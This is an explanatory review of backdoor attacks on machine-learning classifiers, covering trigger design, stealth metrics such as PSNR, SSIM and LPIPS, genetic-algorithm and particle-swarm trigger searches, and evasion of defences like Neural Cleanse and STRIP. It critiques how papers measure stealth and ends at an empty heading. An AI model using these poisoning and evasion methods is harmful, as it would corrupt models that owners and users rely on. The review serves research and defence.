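# Searching for backdoor triggers with genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning: attack success against detectability

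## Backdoors, triggers and how stealth is measured

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that the model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a particular change, called the trigger. Otherwise the model works as its owner expects. For example, a traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor might read ordinary signs correctly but mistake a stop sign for a speed limit when it has a yellow sticker on it. Gu and colleagues described such attacks in 2017 under the name BadNets, and researchers have since planted backdoors in models that handle text, speech and malware.

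An attacker wants a trigger that works nearly every time and that nobody notices, but these goals conflict. BadNets used a simple, hand-designed patch as its trigger. Later researchers automated the search for triggers, some of them with evolutionary algorithms or reinforcement learning, which can run without access to the internals of the victim model (the model the attacker wants to backdoor). Judging whether such a search makes triggers stealthier requires a measure of stealth, and the usual measures are less reliable than the precision of published results suggests.

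### A backdoor in a digit classifier

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) planted backdoors in three of the simplest classifiers in common use. They took 8,000 training images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, from the MNIST collection. At the lowest poisoning rate, they altered 5% of the training set, or 400 images, all of digits other than zero. They turned a 3 by 3 block in the bottom right corner of each of these images white and changed the label to "zero". They then trained the classifiers as usual.

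Ordinary training is enough to create the backdoor, because it adjusts the model to fit the labels, and every training image with the white block is labelled zero. Logistic regression, for example, scores each possible digit by a weighted sum of the pixels. The easiest way to fit the altered images is to give the nine corner pixels a large weight in favour of zero. That corner is almost always black in unaltered images, so the extra weight has little effect until someone turns the corner white.

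Khan and Abusaqer first tested the poisoned logistic regression on 2,000 untouched images. It scored 90.10%, one image better than the same model trained on clean data (90.05%). They then stamped the block on the test digits that were not zeros, and the model classified 98.56% of them as zeros. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, classified all of them as zeros. Khan and Abusaqer repeated the work on pictures of clothing and at poisoning rates up to 20%, and attack success never fell below 96.67%.

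They also gave 20% of the digit images random wrong labels, with no trigger. That lowered the logistic regression's accuracy by seven percentage points, enough for its owner to notice in a routine check. Backdoor poisoning of the same share of the images lowered it by a quarter of a point.

The share of the training data that the attacker has altered is the poisoning rate. Benign accuracy is the backdoored model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is a fraction:

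attack success rate = (triggered inputs from non-target classes that receive the attacker's chosen output) ÷ (all triggered inputs from non-target classes)

Some researchers include images from the target class when they measure attack success. Koffas (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks*, a master's thesis at Delft, divides the number of target-class predictions by the number of all predictions on a triggered test set. With ten equally common classes, a perfectly accurate model that ignored the trigger would still score 10%, because a tenth of the images belong to the target class. Other researchers report success for a single source class, such as dogs that the model should classify as cats. A difference of a few percentage points between two papers may therefore come from how they count success.

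Koffas also sets a strict standard for benign accuracy, which is that the poisoned model should be at least as accurate as one trained without the backdoor. Few attacks fully meet it. In Khan and Abusaqer's worst case, a linear classifier on the clothing images at a 20% poisoning rate, accuracy dropped from 76.65% to 73.35%. Most researchers accept a small loss, which is reasonable because an owner who has only the poisoned model has no clean model to compare it with.

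### Measuring a change to an image

Benign accuracy measures the model's outward behaviour but not whether a person would notice the trigger in the data. *Flashy Backdoor* (2024), a study of triggers for event cameras, notes that datasets are often too large to check by eye. Researchers therefore estimate imperceptibility (how hard it is for a person to notice the trigger) by comparing each altered image with its original.

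The plainest comparison is the l2 distance. For an image with n pixel values x₁ … xₙ and an altered copy x′₁ … x′ₙ, take the difference at each pixel, square it, add up the squares and take the root:

l2 = √( Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² )

Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, starts from the mean squared error (MSE), which is the same sum divided by n, and expresses it in decibels relative to the largest value a pixel can take:

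PSNR = 10 · log₁₀( MAX² ÷ MSE )

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. Identical images have an infinite PSNR.

In a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels with levels from 0 to 255, raising all 1,024 pixels by 4 levels gives a sum of squared differences of 1,024 × 16 = 16,384. The l2 distance is then 128, the mean squared error is 16, and PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(65,025 ÷ 16), or about 36 dB. Changing only a 3 by 3 patch of the original image from black to white gives a sum of squared differences of 9 × 65,025, an l2 distance of 765 and a PSNR of about 21 dB.

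| Change to a 32 by 32 grey image | l2 distance | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel up by 4 levels | 128 | about 36 dB |
| One pixel up by 128 levels | 128 | about 36 dB |
| 3 by 3 patch up by 255 levels | 765 | about 21 dB |

The patch scores far worse than the uniform shift on both measures, which matches what people would see. Few people would notice a 1.6% change in brightness, but a white square on a dark background is obvious. The single pixel in the middle row, which changes by half the full range, has exactly the same l2 distance and PSNR as the uniform shift, yet it is visible as a dot on a flat background. This happens because both measures depend only on the sum of the squared differences, not on where the differences are or what pattern they form.

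For images of the same size, l2 distance and PSNR give the same ranking, since each can be computed from the other. Across sizes, the rankings can differ. The same 4-level shift on a 224 by 224 image has an l2 distance of 896, but its PSNR is still 36 dB. A third option, capping the change to any single pixel, would distinguish the dot from the shift. It would not distinguish a uniform shift of 4 levels from a checkerboard that alternates between plus 4 and minus 4, although only the checkerboard adds a texture.

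Two further measures are designed to match human perception more closely. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small neighbourhoods of the two images by their average brightness, their contrast and how their pixel values rise and fall together. It equals 1 for identical images. The uniform shift doesn't change contrast or pattern, so in a mid-grey area it lowers SSIM by less than 0.001. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a neural network already trained to recognise images and measures the distance between their internal features, with zero meaning no difference. *I2I Backdoor* (2024), a study of image-restoration models, argues for LPIPS on the grounds that two images can be close pixel by pixel and still look different to a person.

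The measures often rank triggers differently. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) compares several older triggers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. A white 4 by 4 block in the corner had a PSNR of 23.8 dB and an SSIM of 0.941, while a faint wave across the whole picture had a PSNR of 25.2 dB and an SSIM of 0.871. The wave is therefore stealthier by PSNR and the block by SSIM. SSIM and LPIPS can also give opposite rankings. In *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024), one attack on CIFAR-10 has a better SSIM than another (0.9995 against 0.9905) but a worse LPIPS (0.0843 against 0.0457).

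Authors who can choose their measure can therefore often find one that favours a new trigger. *IU* (2026), which presents a trigger built to be invisible, reports mixed results more openly than most papers. At PSNR settings of 26 and 28 dB, its trigger has a higher PSNR than a rival trigger, which scores about 19 dB, but has no advantage on SSIM or LPIPS. It does better on all three measures only above 30 dB, and its attack success rate drops at 32 and 34 dB.

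SSIM and LPIPS both understate how visible a small patch is, because they average over the whole image and a patch greatly changes a few neighbourhoods while leaving the rest untouched. In *Let's Focus* (2024), a plain square trigger on CIFAR-10 has an LPIPS of 0.0015, close to the zero of an unchanged image. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) groups the BadNets patch with the triggers of low LPIPS, below 0.11, and treats values up to 0.29 for its own triggers as safely imperceptible. Anyone can see the BadNets patch, so a score below these thresholds is weak evidence that people would miss a trigger.

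All four measures also need the original image, which a person looking through a scraped dataset does not have. That person judges whether the picture looks odd. Sunglasses and earrings, which have served as triggers for face recognition, change many pixels without looking suspicious, while a faint wave in a clear sky looks wrong even though it changes little. Wang and colleagues concede that how to measure this quality is "still an open problem", and a test with human viewers would be more informative than a more precise SSIM score.

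### Hidden from people, hidden from defences

Imperceptibility is how hard a trigger is for people to notice, while detectability is how likely an inspection or a defence is to flag the input, the training data or the model. *3S-Attack* (Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes invisibility to people from invisibility to defence methods. A trigger can have either kind of invisibility without the other.

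A trigger that no one can see may still leave traces. If the attacker relabels the altered images, a reviewer who opens one sees a normal photograph of a dog under the label "cat". Some software defences look for unusual energy in an image's frequencies, the fine and coarse patterns that make it up. Others feed the training images through the model and check whether the images of one class fall into two groups inside the network, those the model recognises by their content and those it recognises by the trigger.

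A conspicuous trigger can still blend smoothly into what a model learns. In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed six attacks through training and estimated how much information the network's last hidden layer retained about its input. They used these estimates to score how smoothly each backdoor merged with the rest of what the model learned. The BadNets patch, the most conspicuous of the six triggers, scored consistently well, and better than many invisible triggers.

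Despite that result, an attacker who uses the patch still risks detection. For each class, Neural Cleanse, an early and widely used defence, searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign every input to that class. It flags any class that needs only an abnormally small change, so a small fixed patch is the kind of trigger it is suited to finding. Koffas lists studies in which large triggers evaded Neural Cleanse, and Wang and colleagues evaded it with a faint pattern across the whole image. Their backdoored models scored 1.62 and 1.85 on its anomaly index, below the alarm level of 2.

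So detectability is only meaningful relative to a named defence and its error rate. Wang and colleagues also tried STRIP, a defence that blends an incoming image with clean ones and flags it if the model's prediction changes unusually little. On CIFAR-10, STRIP missed 77% of the triggered images and wrongly rejected 11% of the clean ones. The attack usually evades STRIP, but being caught nearly a quarter of the time would matter to an attacker who needs many tries.

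The amount of poisoned data also matters. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that methods for cleaning training data work best when the attacker has altered a fairly large share of it, which creates a trade-off between attack success and detectability. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) shows how success rises with the number of altered images. Its attack makes small changes to correctly labelled images, so the training data never contains the trigger. The attack succeeded 25% of the time with 50 altered images out of CIFAR-10's 50,000, 72% with 250 and 85% with 500. Benign accuracy barely changed, so an owner who monitored only that figure would not have noticed the attack in any of these runs.

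### What the attacker can reach

How hard it is to find a good trigger depends on what the attacker can access. The weakest attacker who can still plant a backdoor controls only part of the training data. Such an attacker can post altered images online for others to collect, or work for a firm that gathers or labels data. Yin and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who cannot see the model, its parameters or its loss function (the error score that training minimizes).

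In a dirty-label attack, the attacker changes the labels of the altered examples, as Khan and Abusaqer did. In a clean-label attack, the labels remain correct, either because someone else assigns them or because the attacker wants the data to pass a review. Clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned examples, according to NIST. Both kinds of attack require access at two separate times, first to poison the training data and later to add the trigger to an input while the model is in use.

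At the second level, query access, the attacker sends inputs to a model, often through a paid online service, and receives labels or confidence scores. The attacker can use these outputs to test a candidate trigger on the real system or to train an imitation of it, but queries alone can't plant a backdoor in the model's weights.

At the third level, the attacker controls training itself. Large training runs are expensive, so companies rent computing power or buy finished models, and whoever performs the training can directly alter the loss function, the code or the weights. This attacker has access to every gradient and can adjust the trigger and the model together. Yin and colleagues consider this position rare and risky, because a customer who discovers the backdoor knows whom to blame. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) likewise treats poisoned data as the common route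 and control of training as the more complex one.

The term "black-box" covers several of these levels. At a minimum, it means the attacker has no access to the victim model's weights or gradients. NIST allows a black-box attacker to send queries. Souri and colleagues use the term for an attacker who does not know the victim's architecture or training settings but can still alter some of its training images. Two black-box results may therefore assume quite different access, so readers have to check what each attacker can still do.

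### Choosing a trigger before the model exists

An attacker who can only poison data and wants the best possible trigger must choose one before measuring how well it works, because a trigger gets its effect from training. A white square in the corner of an image, for example, does nothing to a digit classifier until the classifier has trained on poisoned images that contain it.

This makes trigger search a two-level problem. Write t for the trigger, D(t) for the training data with t planted in it, and θ(t) for the model parameters that result from training on D(t). The attacker looks for

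the t that maximises  S(θ(t), t) − λ · V(t)

where  θ(t) = the θ that minimises the training loss on D(t)

Here S is the attack success rate, V is some measure of visibility such as the l2 distance, and λ sets how much success the attacker will give up for a less visible trigger. A fuller version would also penalise lost benign accuracy. The second line is the inner level, a complete training run that must be repeated for each new t.

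Fooling a finished model that has no backdoor is much easier than searching for a trigger, because the model is fixed and the attacker can score each candidate with one query. NIST reports that recent black-box methods of this sort often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. In trigger search, the same number of trials could mean 1,000 training runs, which would take about a week at ten minutes each.

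Gradients could make the search far more direct, because a gradient gives, for every pixel, the direction and rate at which a small change would improve the score. But an attacker may not have them. If the victim model is unknown, the attacker has no weights from which to compute a gradient. The trigger may also consist of discrete choices, such as words or numbers of packets, which can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. NIST cites two studies of network security in which attacks designed for continuous data produced inputs that could not exist. Even an attacker who knows the model completely would have to compute an exact gradient back through every update of the training run inside the search loop, which Souri and colleagues call intractable for deep networks.

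An attacker who does not know the victim model usually trains a surrogate model to stand in for it. The attacker plants a candidate trigger in the surrogate's training data, trains the surrogate, measures attack success and benign accuracy, and uses the results to choose the next candidate. Only the final trigger goes into the data that the victim will collect. This approach assumes that different networks trained on similar data learn to rely on similar features. Yin and colleagues make the same assumption when they use a preliminary model with only acceptable accuracy to identify the image features that the victim will probably depend on.

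Souri and colleagues fix the trigger, a colourful patch, in advance and use a surrogate model to search for slight changes to training images that will make the victim respond to it. Instead of computing the exact gradient, they approximate it by adjusting the images until a training step on them points in the same direction as the step the attacker wants. They first did this on a surrogate trained only on clean data, but the changes fitted that surrogate too closely, because a real victim changes as it learns from the poisoned images. Retraining the surrogate on the altered images several times during the search often raised attack success by more than 20%. A search that saves time by scoring every candidate on one frozen model also risks fitting its results too closely to that model.

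Their method still needs gradients from the surrogate, whereas evolutionary search needs none. It keeps a collection of candidate triggers, ranks them by a score called fitness, and forms new candidates by altering and combining the better ones. The fitness can come from any procedure that returns a number, including a full training run followed by a test, and a candidate can be a list of packets or a grid of pixels. *LADDER* (2024) applies such a search to image triggers, partly because gradient methods proved sensitive to how the attacker weighted success against stealth (the λ above). Evolutionary search needs many trials because, without a gradient, it has to test which changes help. Even then, the best candidate it finds may not be close to the best possible one.

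In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and gradually learns a policy, a rule that selects an action in each situation, so as to collect as much reward as possible. To build a text trigger, the agent might add one word per action, with a reward that depends on how the model responds to the finished phrase. To attack a system that makes decisions over time, such as a controller, the policy might choose when to show the trigger. Rewards can come from queries alone, so this method also works without gradients. However, it needs a great many trials, and a reward that arrives only at the end gives little information about which action earned it. The outcome also depends heavily on how the designer defines the reward. If the reward does not penalise odd phrases or visible patches, nothing trains the agent to avoid them.

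## A genetic algorithm that fits triggers to network traffic

Network operators use classifiers to sort traffic into types such as web browsing, email and file transfer, and to detect attacks. A program called a feature extractor summarises each connection as a row of numbers, such as packet counts, sizes and timings, and most of these classifiers read only that row, not the packets themselves. A trigger can therefore consist of chosen values for a few of the numbers. An attacker who has planted such a trigger could later send hostile traffic that the classifier labels as ordinary browsing.

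In *Genetic Algorithm-Based Dynamic Backdoor Attack on Federated Learning-Based Network Traffic Classification*, Nazzal, Aljaafari and colleagues (2023) used a genetic algorithm, the best-known kind of evolutionary search, to choose which columns to change and what values to put there. They report that their method, GABAttack, succeeds "while maintaining almost invisible activity". It isn't obvious what "invisible" means here, since nobody looks at rows of traffic statistics the way they look at photographs.

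### A shared model and a few dishonest clients

GABAttack targets federated learning, in which many clients train one model without pooling their data. This suits network owners because traffic records can reveal weak points in a network. In each round, a central server sends the current model to a group of clients, which might be separate company networks. Each client trains its copy on its own traffic and returns the updated model. The server then combines the updates, typically by averaging.

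This arrangement also prevents the server from inspecting the training data. An attacker who controls a client can alter its examples and labels and train on them in any way. The attacker's main obstacle is dilution. If the server averages ten updates equally, one malicious client contributes only a tenth of the result.

Nazzal and colleagues assume an attacker who controls a few clients, receives the shared model's weights from the server every round and can record legitimate traffic. This is not a black-box attack, because the attacker could compute gradients from the weights, although the genetic algorithm doesn't use them. Other federated attacks do use gradients. *SPA* (2025) adjusts its trigger by minimising a loss function on the current shared model. *Lurking in the shadows* (2024) tunes trigger values, including values in tables of traffic from internet-connected devices, by aligning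 the gradients of the backdoor task with those of the main task. Nazzal and colleagues did not compare their search with any gradient method, so their results don't show whether an attacker with this much access gains anything by using a genetic algorithm instead.

### One generation with invented numbers

A genetic algorithm works on candidates called chromosomes, which are written in a fixed format. In GABAttack, a chromosome lists a few positions in the traffic record and the value to write at each. The paper's illustration shows a record of 18 values with a trigger that replaces three of them.

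The algorithm begins with an arbitrary population of candidates and gives each one a fitness score. GABAttack's score is

f = ASR − γ · CAD

ASR is the attack success rate. CAD is the clean model's accuracy on benign data minus the backdoored model's, and γ sets how heavily that drop counts. Taken literally, the formula requires training a separate backdoored model for every candidate. A malicious client can do this on its own machine, starting from the shared model, which takes much less computation per trial than training from scratch.

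Suppose a record has eight features with values from 0 to 9, a trigger sets two of them, and γ is 3. The scores in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Trigger | ASR | CAD | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | feature 2 = 9, feature 7 = 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B | feature 3 = 1, feature 5 = 6 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| C | feature 1 = 8, feature 6 = 8 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| D | feature 4 = 2, feature 8 = 3 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

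Selection picks the parents of the next generation. The simplest rule takes the two candidates with the highest scores, here A and B. Candidate C has the best attack success but loses too much accuracy. The attacker's choice of γ affects the search. If γ were 0.5 instead of 3, C would score 0.80 and A 0.75, and those two would become the parents.

Crossover combines parts of the parents into new candidates. Swapping the second halves of A and B gives E (feature 2 = 9, feature 5 = 6) and F (feature 3 = 1, feature 7 = 4). Mutation then makes a small random change, here raising F's value for feature 7 from 4 to 5. Without mutation, the search could only rearrange settings that were already in the first population.

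| Child | Trigger | ASR | CAD | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | feature 2 = 9, feature 5 = 6 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| F | feature 3 = 1, feature 7 = 5 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.34 |

The algorithm keeps the best four of the six candidates, which are E, B, A and F. The top fitness has risen from 0.57 to 0.73, although F is less fit than either parent. Many versions of the algorithm also keep a few poor candidates, because one of them may contain a useful setting. Dropping C, for example, discards the settings with the highest attack success.

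The cycle repeats until it reaches a set number of generations or the best score stops improving. A genetic algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best possible trigger. Nazzal and colleagues write that one is likely to produce "globally optimized outcomes", but they did not compare theirs with even a random search.

The fitness score also leaves out most aspects of stealth. It includes no penalty for changing many features, using odd values or setting off a defence. Nazzal and colleagues expect a trigger tailored to the input to be stealthy in these ways. In their federated experiments, however, each malicious client uses its whole training set to search for the best values and locations, so the trigger seems to be tailored to the client's data rather than to each connection.

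### Near-perfect success without a comparison

All the reported experiments use one dataset, which comes from *Discriminators for use in flow-based classification* (Moore, Zuev and Crogan, 2005). The traffic was recorded on a single day in August 2003 at a research facility with about 1,000 users. The dataset holds roughly 377,000 connections, each described by 248 features, of which Nazzal and colleagues used 216. They trained three neural networks of increasing size to sort connections into classes such as web, mail, database and attack.

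The first test of GABAttack used ordinary, centralised training with full access to the model. The backdoored networks had benign accuracies of 93.16%, 95.75% and 95.59%, and attack success rates of 99%, 100% and 100%.

The paper concludes that the attack doesn't compromise accuracy, but it gives only one accuracy figure per network and omits the accuracy of the same network trained on clean data. Readers therefore can't calculate the drop in accuracy, which is one of the two quantities in the fitness score. The paper also doesn't identify the target class or specify whether test connections from that class counted as successes.

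Nazzal and colleagues also report no baseline for attack success, whether a random trigger, a fixed trigger chosen by hand or a rival attack. This matters because an attacker who can relabel training data often succeeds without a search. Khan and Abusaqer's white corner block, for example, worked almost every time with no optimisation. GABAttack's near-perfect scores show that its triggers work, but a much cruder trigger might have worked equally well.

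In the federated experiments, ten clients took part in each round, and each client's data had a similar mix of traffic. The attack began in the fourth round. Each malicious client ran its own search and planted its own trigger in up to half of its data. The paper reports an average attack success of about 99.98% in the attack round, then 98.73% and 98.20% in the rounds that followed. It introduces these figures with "As for the centralized setting", but only federated training proceeds in rounds, so it is unclear which experiments they come from.

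How much of the system the attacker had to control is unclear. The share of malicious clients is 10% in the text but 20% and 50% in the captions of the two result plots. With ten equally weighted clients, the attacker could therefore be supplying anywhere from a tenth to half of each update, and an attacker with half the clients hardly has to worry about dilution. The even split of the data also helps the attacker, because a trigger that suits one client's traffic will probably suit everyone's, whereas real networks differ far more. If the slight decline after the attack round does come from the federated experiments, it fits an observation in *SPA* that benign updates can gradually wear a backdoor away. However, two further figures are too few to tell how long this backdoor would last.

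### Traffic that could not exist

For traffic, "almost invisible" could mean that the packets are valid, that they look statistically normal, or that the classifier's accuracy doesn't change. GABAttack's evaluation covers only accuracy.

Validity is a problem because many of the features in Moore and colleagues' dataset are computed from the same packets. The average segment size, for instance, is the number of data bytes divided by the number of data packets. A connection that carries 5,000 data bytes in 10 data packets must have an average segment size of 500 bytes. If the search changes the average to 900 without changing the other two features, no connection could produce the resulting record.

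A malicious client can still train on such a record, since nobody checks its data. But if the operator runs the feature extractor, an attacker who wants to use the backdoor can send only packets. The extractor will never compute an impossible combination from packets, so a trigger that requires one would never fire. Nazzal and colleagues tested triggers on the feature records and describe no step for turning a trigger into packets, so their success rates apply to edited records and may not carry over to live traffic.

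Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *PCAP-Backdoor*, raise the same objection to attacks that edit features directly. They instead add packets to the raw traffic and let the extractor compute the features. When they copied existing packets into a recording unchanged, Wireshark, a common tool for inspecting traffic, warned about reused ports and acknowledgements of data missing from the recording. Their adjusted packets produced no warnings in the recording they show.

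Their attack was also less reliable than GABAttack. With 2% of the training data poisoned, it succeeded on 98% of one kind of hostile traffic but on only 39% of traffic from Mirai, a network of hijacked devices. It may have been less reliable partly because the attacker could add only correctly labelled benign traffic and didn't know the model's architecture.

### Traffic that looks normal

Valid packets can still stand out; a burst of connections at an unusual hour, for example, might alert an operator. Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, therefore treat validity and inconspicuousness as separate requirements. They built triggers from real sequences of connections, and in one version used a statistical model of normal traffic to fill in details that the backdoor didn't depend on. They concede that this version could generate connections that are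 impossible in practice.

To test whether the poisoned data looked normal, they trained an anomaly detector on clean traffic and then ran it on that data. Its precision-recall score was between 0.045 and 0.099, where 1 is perfect. That is too low to help a defender much, though probably better than chance, since a random ranking would score about 0.01 if 1% of the points were poisoned, as in the training set.

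Their second test used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are and equals zero when they are identical. The distance between the poisoned and clean training sets was well below 0.24, the distance between ordinary training and test traffic. This is weak evidence that the attack is hard to detect, because almost all the records in the two training sets are the same. If 1% of the records were poisoned, the distance could not exceed about 0.07 even if those records looked like nothing in the clean traffic, so the attack would be almost certain to pass the test.

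Which trigger was stealthiest also depended on the test. The version filled in by the statistical model had the smallest Jensen-Shannon distance, but with one method of choosing features it was the easiest for the anomaly detector to find, scoring 0.078 against 0.056 for the plain trigger and 0.045 for a shortened one. Image triggers show the same pattern with PSNR and SSIM, so a single favourable measure is weak evidence of stealth for traffic triggers as well.

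Unchanged accuracy is even weaker evidence when one class is rare, as hostile traffic usually is. Before any attack, one of Severi and colleagues' neural networks was 99.9% accurate but missed 11% of the malicious examples. They therefore tracked the F1 score, which falls when a model misses rare-class examples or raises false alarms, and found that it dropped by less than 0.037 on average. GABAttack's evaluation relies on overall accuracy, which could stay high even if the classifier became noticeably worse at catching attacks.

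### What the server can see

In federated learning, the server operator is the person most likely to notice an attack, and sees the clients' updates rather than their traffic. A malicious update that differs sharply from the others could expose the attacker even if the trigger looks ordinary.

Nazzal and colleagues do consider this risk. Their description of the attack includes a penalty, separate from the fitness score, on the distance between a malicious client's update and the average benign update. The attacker can't see the other clients' updates, so it has to estimate that average from the shared model. They acknowledge that the penalty can't ensure a close match, because quite different sets of weights can give a similar loss. They report no measured distances and test no defence that screens updates.

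*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), a study of image classifiers, argues that claims of stealth need measurements of the inputs, the model's internal features and its weights, because an attack can be hard to notice in one and obvious in another. For GABAttack, the weights would be the most useful to measure first, because they are what the server receives.

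## Single-objective searches over colour and image frequencies

Any grid of pixel values is a valid image, so an attacker can't produce invalid data by editing one. But people who look at the image may notice the trigger. There are also too many possible triggers to search without restrictions, because even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers and every trial requires some training.

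Two studies fix the general form of the trigger in advance and search over only a few numbers. One trigger shifts the colour of the whole image, and the other adds a few faint waves to it. Both searches rank candidates mainly by one score, estimated attack success, and use fixed limits to keep the trigger from becoming too visible.

### One colour shift for every pixel

In *Color Backdoor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023) add the same three numbers to every pixel of an image. A colour space describes each colour by three numbers, such as its amounts of red, green and blue. Jiang and colleagues tried six colour spaces and mainly report results for LUV, which uses one number for lightness and two for colour. If a pixel is p = (p₁, p₂, p₃) and the trigger is t = (t₁, t₂, t₃), the altered pixel is

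p′ = (p₁ + t₁, p₂ + t₂, p₃ + t₃)

A colour shift changes the tint of a photograph but leaves the shapes in it intact. Jiang and colleagues argue that people recognise objects by shape more than by colour, so the altered picture still looks natural. However, large shifts look wrong, and small ones are hard for a model to learn.

The attacker in this study supplies training data, relabels the altered images as the target class and knows nothing about the victim model. To score a trigger, the attacker trains a surrogate model on poisoned images for a few passes through the data and uses its remaining loss on those images as the score. A low loss after such short training suggests that other models will also learn the trigger easily. The surrogates were apparently AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG11, image classifiers that the *Appendix for Color Backdoor* (2023) lists among the attack's settings.

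### How the swarm updates its candidates

Jiang and colleagues searched for the best colour shift with particle swarm optimisation, which keeps a population of candidates called particles. Each particle has a position, which here is a candidate shift, and a velocity, which is the next change to that position. The algorithm also stores the best position that each particle has reached and the best that the whole swarm has reached.

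In every round, it updates each particle's velocity v and position t:

v ← ω·v + a·(own best − t) + b·(swarm best − t)

t ← t + v

The first term keeps the particle moving roughly as before, and ω sets how much of the old velocity remains. The second pulls it towards its own best position and the third towards the swarm's best. The algorithm draws the weights a and b at random each time, so particles don't all follow the same path.

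Take one of the three numbers in a colour shift, with invented values. The particle is at 0.30 with a velocity of −0.02, its own best position is 0.24 and the swarm's best is 0.10. If ω is 0.5, a is 0.5 and b is 0.4, the new velocity is

0.5 × (−0.02) + 0.5 × (0.24 − 0.30) + 0.4 × (0.10 − 0.30) = −0.01 − 0.03 − 0.08 = −0.12

The particle moves to 0.18, between the two best positions. The algorithm then scores the new shift and updates the stored bests if the score is better.

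A particle swarm keeps all its candidates and moves them, whereas GABAttack's genetic algorithm discards and recombines candidates. Moving candidates suits triggers made of continuous numbers better than triggers made of words.

Jiang and colleagues used 200 particles and 20 rounds, so the search scored about 4,200 candidates, including the starting positions. It took 1.79 hours on CIFAR-10, or roughly 1.5 seconds per candidate. At that speed, the score can only roughly indicate what a fully trained model would learn.

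*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) uses a similar search for a different purpose. It runs a particle swarm, with fixed weights instead of random ones, to find colour changes that make images less useful for training.

### Candidates that break a limit

Low loss alone would favour large, obvious shifts. Jiang and colleagues therefore set a minimum PSNR, a minimum SSIM and a maximum LPIPS, and measured how far each candidate fell short:

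e₁ = max(0, minimum PSNR − PSNR)

e₂ = max(0, minimum SSIM − SSIM)

e₃ = max(0, LPIPS − maximum LPIPS)

Each term is zero if the trigger respects that limit. A weighted sum of the three gives the total penalty, and three rules decide which of two candidates is better:

- If both respect all the limits, the one with the lower loss wins.
- If only one respects the limits, it wins, whatever its loss.
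- If neither does, the one with the smaller penalty wins, and loss doesn't count.

Under these rules, no amount of attack success can make up for breaking a limit. Candidates that break a limit still help early in the search, when there may be no acceptable ones, because their penalties show which shifts are closer to acceptable.

Suppose, for simplicity, that LPIPS is the only measure. The table ranks three invented candidates under three different limits.

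| Candidate | Loss | LPIPS | Rank, limit 0.020 | Rank, limit 0.025 | Rank, limit 0.060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.015 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.024 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.050 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The candidates are the same in every column, but each limit produces a different winner.

The formula for the weights gives the largest weight to the measure with the largest total shortfall, although Jiang and colleagues say that it balances the three measures. If candidates typically miss the PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS limits by 2 dB, 0.05 and 0.01, PSNR receives 97% of the weight and contributes over 99.9% of the penalty. The search would then rely almost entirely on PSNR to compare candidates that break the limits, even though an acceptable trigger must meet all three.

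The limits also apply to averages over the poisoned images, so a trigger can be acceptable even if some individual images change more than the limits allow.

### The swarm against other search methods

Jiang and colleagues compared the swarm with a genetic algorithm, a grid search over regularly spaced shifts and a randomly selected shift. They attacked ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes), VGG16 on GTSRB (German traffic signs) and ResNet-34 on ImageNet (larger photographs), with a poisoning rate of 5%. The table gives attack success rates in per cent and the search time on CIFAR-10.

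| Search method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | ImageNet | Hours, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 97.55 | 96.27 | 99.70 | 98.16 | 1.79 |
| Genetic algorithm | 95.90 | 96.41 | 98.87 | 99.27 | 3.22 |
| Grid search | 98.17 | 98.01 | 99.24 | 99.39 | 5.33 |
| Random shift | 92.02 | 83.54 | 91.33 | 87.09 | none |

The swarm was better than the other searches only in speed, although Jiang and colleagues conclude that it is superior. It took about a third as long as the grid search and a little over half as long as the genetic algorithm. It had the highest attack success only on GTSRB, and the grid search beat it on the other three datasets. The differences in attack success are mostly about a percentage point, and the table gives no spread over repeated runs, so they may be partly chance.

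The grid search does well because the trigger is only three numbers. Ten values for each would give 1,000 combinations, few enough for an attacker to try them all. The same grid for a trigger of ten numbers would need ten billion trials.

The random shift is the kind of baseline that Nazzal and colleagues left out of their work on network traffic. The swarm improves on it by between 5.5 and 12.7 percentage points, so searching does help, but a colour shift works most of the time without any search. A stronger baseline would be the best of several thousand random shifts, which would take as much computation as the swarm and might do nearly as well in so small a search space.

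The attack reduced benign accuracy by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 on ImageNet, and left it almost unchanged on GTSRB. A higher poisoning rate raised attack success but lowered accuracy. On GTSRB, a 10% rate lowered accuracy from 93.33% to 87.60%, with almost no gain in success over the 5% rate.

### Colour triggers after processing and against defences

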